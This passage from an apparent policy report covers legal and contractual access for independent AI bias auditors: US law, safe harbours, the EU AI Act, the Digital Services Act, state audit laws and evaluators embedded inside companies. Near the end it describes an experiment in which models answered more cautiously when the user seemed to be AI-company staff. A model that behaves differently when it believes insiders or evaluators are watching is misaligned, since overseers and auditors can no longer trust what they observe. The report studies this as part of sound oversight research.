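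Companies can still sue for breach of contract. LinkedIn spent years in court with hiQ, a firm that scraped public LinkedIn profiles. An appeals court sided with hiQ on the hacking law, but in 2022 a trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement.

Auditors who query APIs are also less clearly protected than those who use public web pages. An API key works like a password, so an API is behind the kind of barrier the court in Sandvig's case had in mind. An auditor who uses a valid key in a way the terms forbid is in much the same position as the officer in *Van Buren*. An auditor who gets banned and opens a new account under another name is in a weaker position, because the provider has explicitly withdrawn permission.

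### A safe harbour for research

A *safe harbour* is a promise not to punish people who follow certain rules. Longpre and colleagues ask AI companies for a legal safe harbour, which would protect good-faith research from lawsuits, and a technical one, which would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. They consider companies' own access programs an inadequate substitute because these have too little funding, reach too few kinds of researcher and are not independent of the company's interests.

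Researchers need a company to promise both not to sue them and not to close their accounts, since a company that has agreed not to sue can still end an audit by closing the account. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers' accounts, so that the protection against closure doesn't extend to everyone who claims to be a researcher.

The legal protection that companies offered in 2024 was mostly for people looking for security flaws. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, OpenAI, Google and Meta paid rewards for reports of security vulnerabilities, and some companies also offered legal protection. But a hiring model's preference for men is not a security vulnerability, so an auditor who discovered it had no such protection. Even for security research, Meta and Anthropic reserved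 the right to decide alone whether someone acted in good faith.

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs reward programs for reporting security flaws, announced a standard safe harbour for good-faith testing of AI systems. CyberScoop reports that the safe harbour also covers AI safety and unintended behaviour, which is closer to what a bias auditor studies. But it protects researchers only when they test a company that has adopted it, and OpenAI and Anthropic keep tighter control over their own programs.

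### Rights of access in the European Union

The EU has gone further than the US in creating legal rights of access, but most of them belong to public authorities.

Article 92 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate *general-purpose AI models*, meaning models like those behind ChatGPT that can perform many tasks. The Commission can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on providers that refuse.

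The Commission can use this power when a provider's documents do not show whether it is obeying the Act, or to investigate systemic risks from the most capable models. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes large-scale harm to fundamental rights, so widespread discrimination could qualify. But universities and newspapers cannot invoke Article 92 themselves.

Article 92 also does not cover a hiring tool that a vendor built on a general-purpose model. The AI Act treats hiring and credit tools as *high-risk systems*, which have separate rules. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can request the documentation for these systems. If the documentation isn't enough to show whether a system discriminates, they can ask for a technical test. These powers will become much more useful in December 2027, the postponed deadline for providers of these systems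 to meet the Act's main requirements.

Companies can sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, while Meta refused. For models with systemic risk, signatories commit to having independent evaluators test the model in most cases, and to giving some of them free access after release. That access can include the model's reasoning and a version with fewer safeguards.

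The code also contains something close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues wanted. Signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for their tests or publications, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules. This is less useful to a bias auditor, because the provider chooses the evaluators and gives them access to study systemic risk. All signatories have to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not on this list, although signatories also have to consider whether their model poses other systemic risks, including to fundamental rights.

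Article 40 of the Digital Services Act is more useful to independent researchers. It applies to online platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large, generally those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It offers two kinds of access:

- Researchers can apply to a national regulator for a platform's internal data. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure. If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to provide the data. This route opened in October 2025.
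- Researchers who meet fewer conditions, including some at non-profits, can collect data that is already public on the platform.

In both cases, the research must concern systemic risks in the EU, which the Digital Services Act explicitly defines to include effects on non-discrimination. LinkedIn is a designated platform, so a researcher could request records showing which groups saw a job advertisement, but most vendors of hiring software are not designated. Article 40 also gives researchers only data. They can use it to measure how real outcomes differ, but they generally cannot run a paired test, because that requires running the model on new inputs.

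The Commission has enforced Article 40 against restrictive terms of service. In December 2025, it fined the social network X €120 million, partly because X's terms prohibited eligible researchers from scraping its public data.

### New state laws on auditors

US states passed several laws about AI audits in 2026, mostly to regulate auditors or reduce catastrophic risks. None of the laws described here gives independent bias auditors a right to query a model.

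California's governor signed two AI auditing laws on September 9. The first, AB 1405, requires the state to set up a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit". Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that both laws define this as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law.

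The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars auditors from auditing their own work, negotiating for a job with the company during the audit, or assigning anyone to the audit who held a relevant job there in the previous 12 months. Auditors must give the company a report that lists any important gaps in the evidence or access they had. An auditor who approved a hiring tool's anti-bias procedures without being able to query the tool, for instance, would have to list that gap. But AB 1405 does not require the company to fill the gaps or publish the report.

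It doesn't mention discrimination either. California law bans discrimination in employment, so an audit of a company's controls for complying with that ban would probably be covered. An audit that sends résumés and compares selection rates may not be, because it tests results rather than internal controls. An earlier version of the second law, SB 813, would have suited such a test better. In June the bill still covered any audit of whether an AI system complies with state law, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026).

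AB 1405 uses the narrower definition of an auditor, someone who assesses a system on behalf of a third party, so academics who query an API on their own initiative probably do not have to register. It is less clear whether a university laboratory that tests a hiring tool for a trade union would have to register, although it too would be testing results.

SB 813 creates a more select category of auditor, the *independent verification organization*. The state has until January 1, 2028 to publish the criteria. These organizations may accept payment from the companies they assess, but the payment cannot depend on the result. Under the final text, also published by CalMatters, no company has to hire one or undergo an audit. Earlier versions would have made it harder to sue a developer whose model had been certified. In the final version, a court may consider an audit that followed the state's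 standards, but the audit does not settle the case.

The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed both laws because it feared California would create a separate system of standards, while OpenAI supported the laws, according to Xinhua. Actual audit requirements may follow. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the laws were a first step and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

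Illinois law SB 315 already requires developers of the most advanced models to undergo an independent audit every year. The corresponding laws in California and New York do not, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). But the audit checks how a developer manages catastrophic risks, and an ordinary hiring tool that selects too few women does not pose one. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, Virginia has ordered a study of how to license auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

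The federal government has relied on a voluntary accord, announced by the White House in September 2026, in which large AI companies committed to bringing in outside assessors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not specify who is qualified or what counts as independent. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave both points unspecified.

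The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most. Discrimination is one of the harms at risk of neglect. Of the US laws in this report, New York City's 2021 law still requires a bias audit most directly, but the Center cites evidence that the law's scope is too narrow to change how employers behave.

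### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have also begun to give selected outsiders much deeper access. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to that of internal risk teams. The next month, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

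Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes two critics of Amodei's plan. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, worries that evaluators who share an office and go to staff drinks will struggle to criticise people who have become their friends. Lilian Edwards, a professor of law, expects commercial and political interests to influence redactions. Amodei answers that Anthropic could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

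A model may also treat insiders differently from other users. Krywko describes an experiment in which Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The answers tended to be more cautious when the user seemed to work at an AI company. The effects were small on average, but an evaluator with a staff account should still check the results using an ordinary one. The experiment is a paired test, and an auditor could use the same design to compare how models treat users of different races or sexes.

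These arrangements mainly serve purposes other than testing for bias. Amodei wanted the evaluators to verify that companies were slowing the growth of AI capabilities. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he has also called for mandatory outside testing in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. OpenAI agrees on the scope of the work with each group, so a group could study discrimination in depth only if OpenAI agreed to include it.

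The table compares these arrangements from a bias auditor's point of view.

| Arrangement | Who gets access | Is discrimination in scope? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission and its appointed experts | Possibly, in general-purpose models |
| EU Code of Practice | Evaluators that the provider selects | Not one of the four named risks |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Approved researchers, to data only | Yes, on very large platforms |
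| Illinois SB 315 | Auditors of the most advanced developers | No, only catastrophic risks |
| California AB 1405 and SB 813 | Nobody by right | Only as part of complying with state law |
| Embedded evaluators | Groups that the company selects | Only if the company agrees |

### Why providers restrict access

Providers have legitimate reasons to limit access, but these reasons justify some limits much better than others.

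Trade secrets are a good reason to protect a model's weights and source code, but a weaker reason to refuse queries, because customers already see the outputs. According to the California committee's analysis, secrecy makes systems hard to evaluate from outside, especially when a decision depends on many factors, as in college admissions. Confidentiality agreements can help when auditors need deeper access. Anthropic's proposal for regulation would forbid evaluators to copy or disclose confidential information but otherwise leave them largely free to publish. Diakopoulos recommends matching the access to the scope of the audit and weighing it against intellectual property, security and privacy.

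Privacy matters most when an auditor wants records of real people. An auditor who tests a system with résumés they wrote themselves needs no personal data. When an audit does need real records, the provider can release group totals with added noise or run the auditor's code itself, so privacy is usually a reason to choose a safer method rather than refuse the audit.

Copying a model by training another on its answers is a more serious concern. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A typical hiring audit sends a few thousand queries, far too few to help copy a model. But the largest audits, such as the one by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million requests, are similar in size to what Anthropic described, and a provider can't be expected to tell an audit from copying by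 the number of queries alone. The provider could raise an auditor's limit after checking who they are and what they plan to send.

Providers also want to prevent harmful use of their models, and a filter cannot easily distinguish a researcher who sends hateful text from someone who means it. This concern justifies checks on some moderation audits and on attempts to defeat a model's safeguards. It hardly applies to an auditor who sends ordinary job applications with different names.

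Identifying auditors would ease the last two concerns, but it would also make it easier for a provider to treat their queries differently. Universities could reduce this risk by approving researchers' accounts, which would confirm that each account belongs to a genuine researcher without revealing the research topic. The auditor would still need to check some answers through an ordinary customer's account, with that customer's permission.
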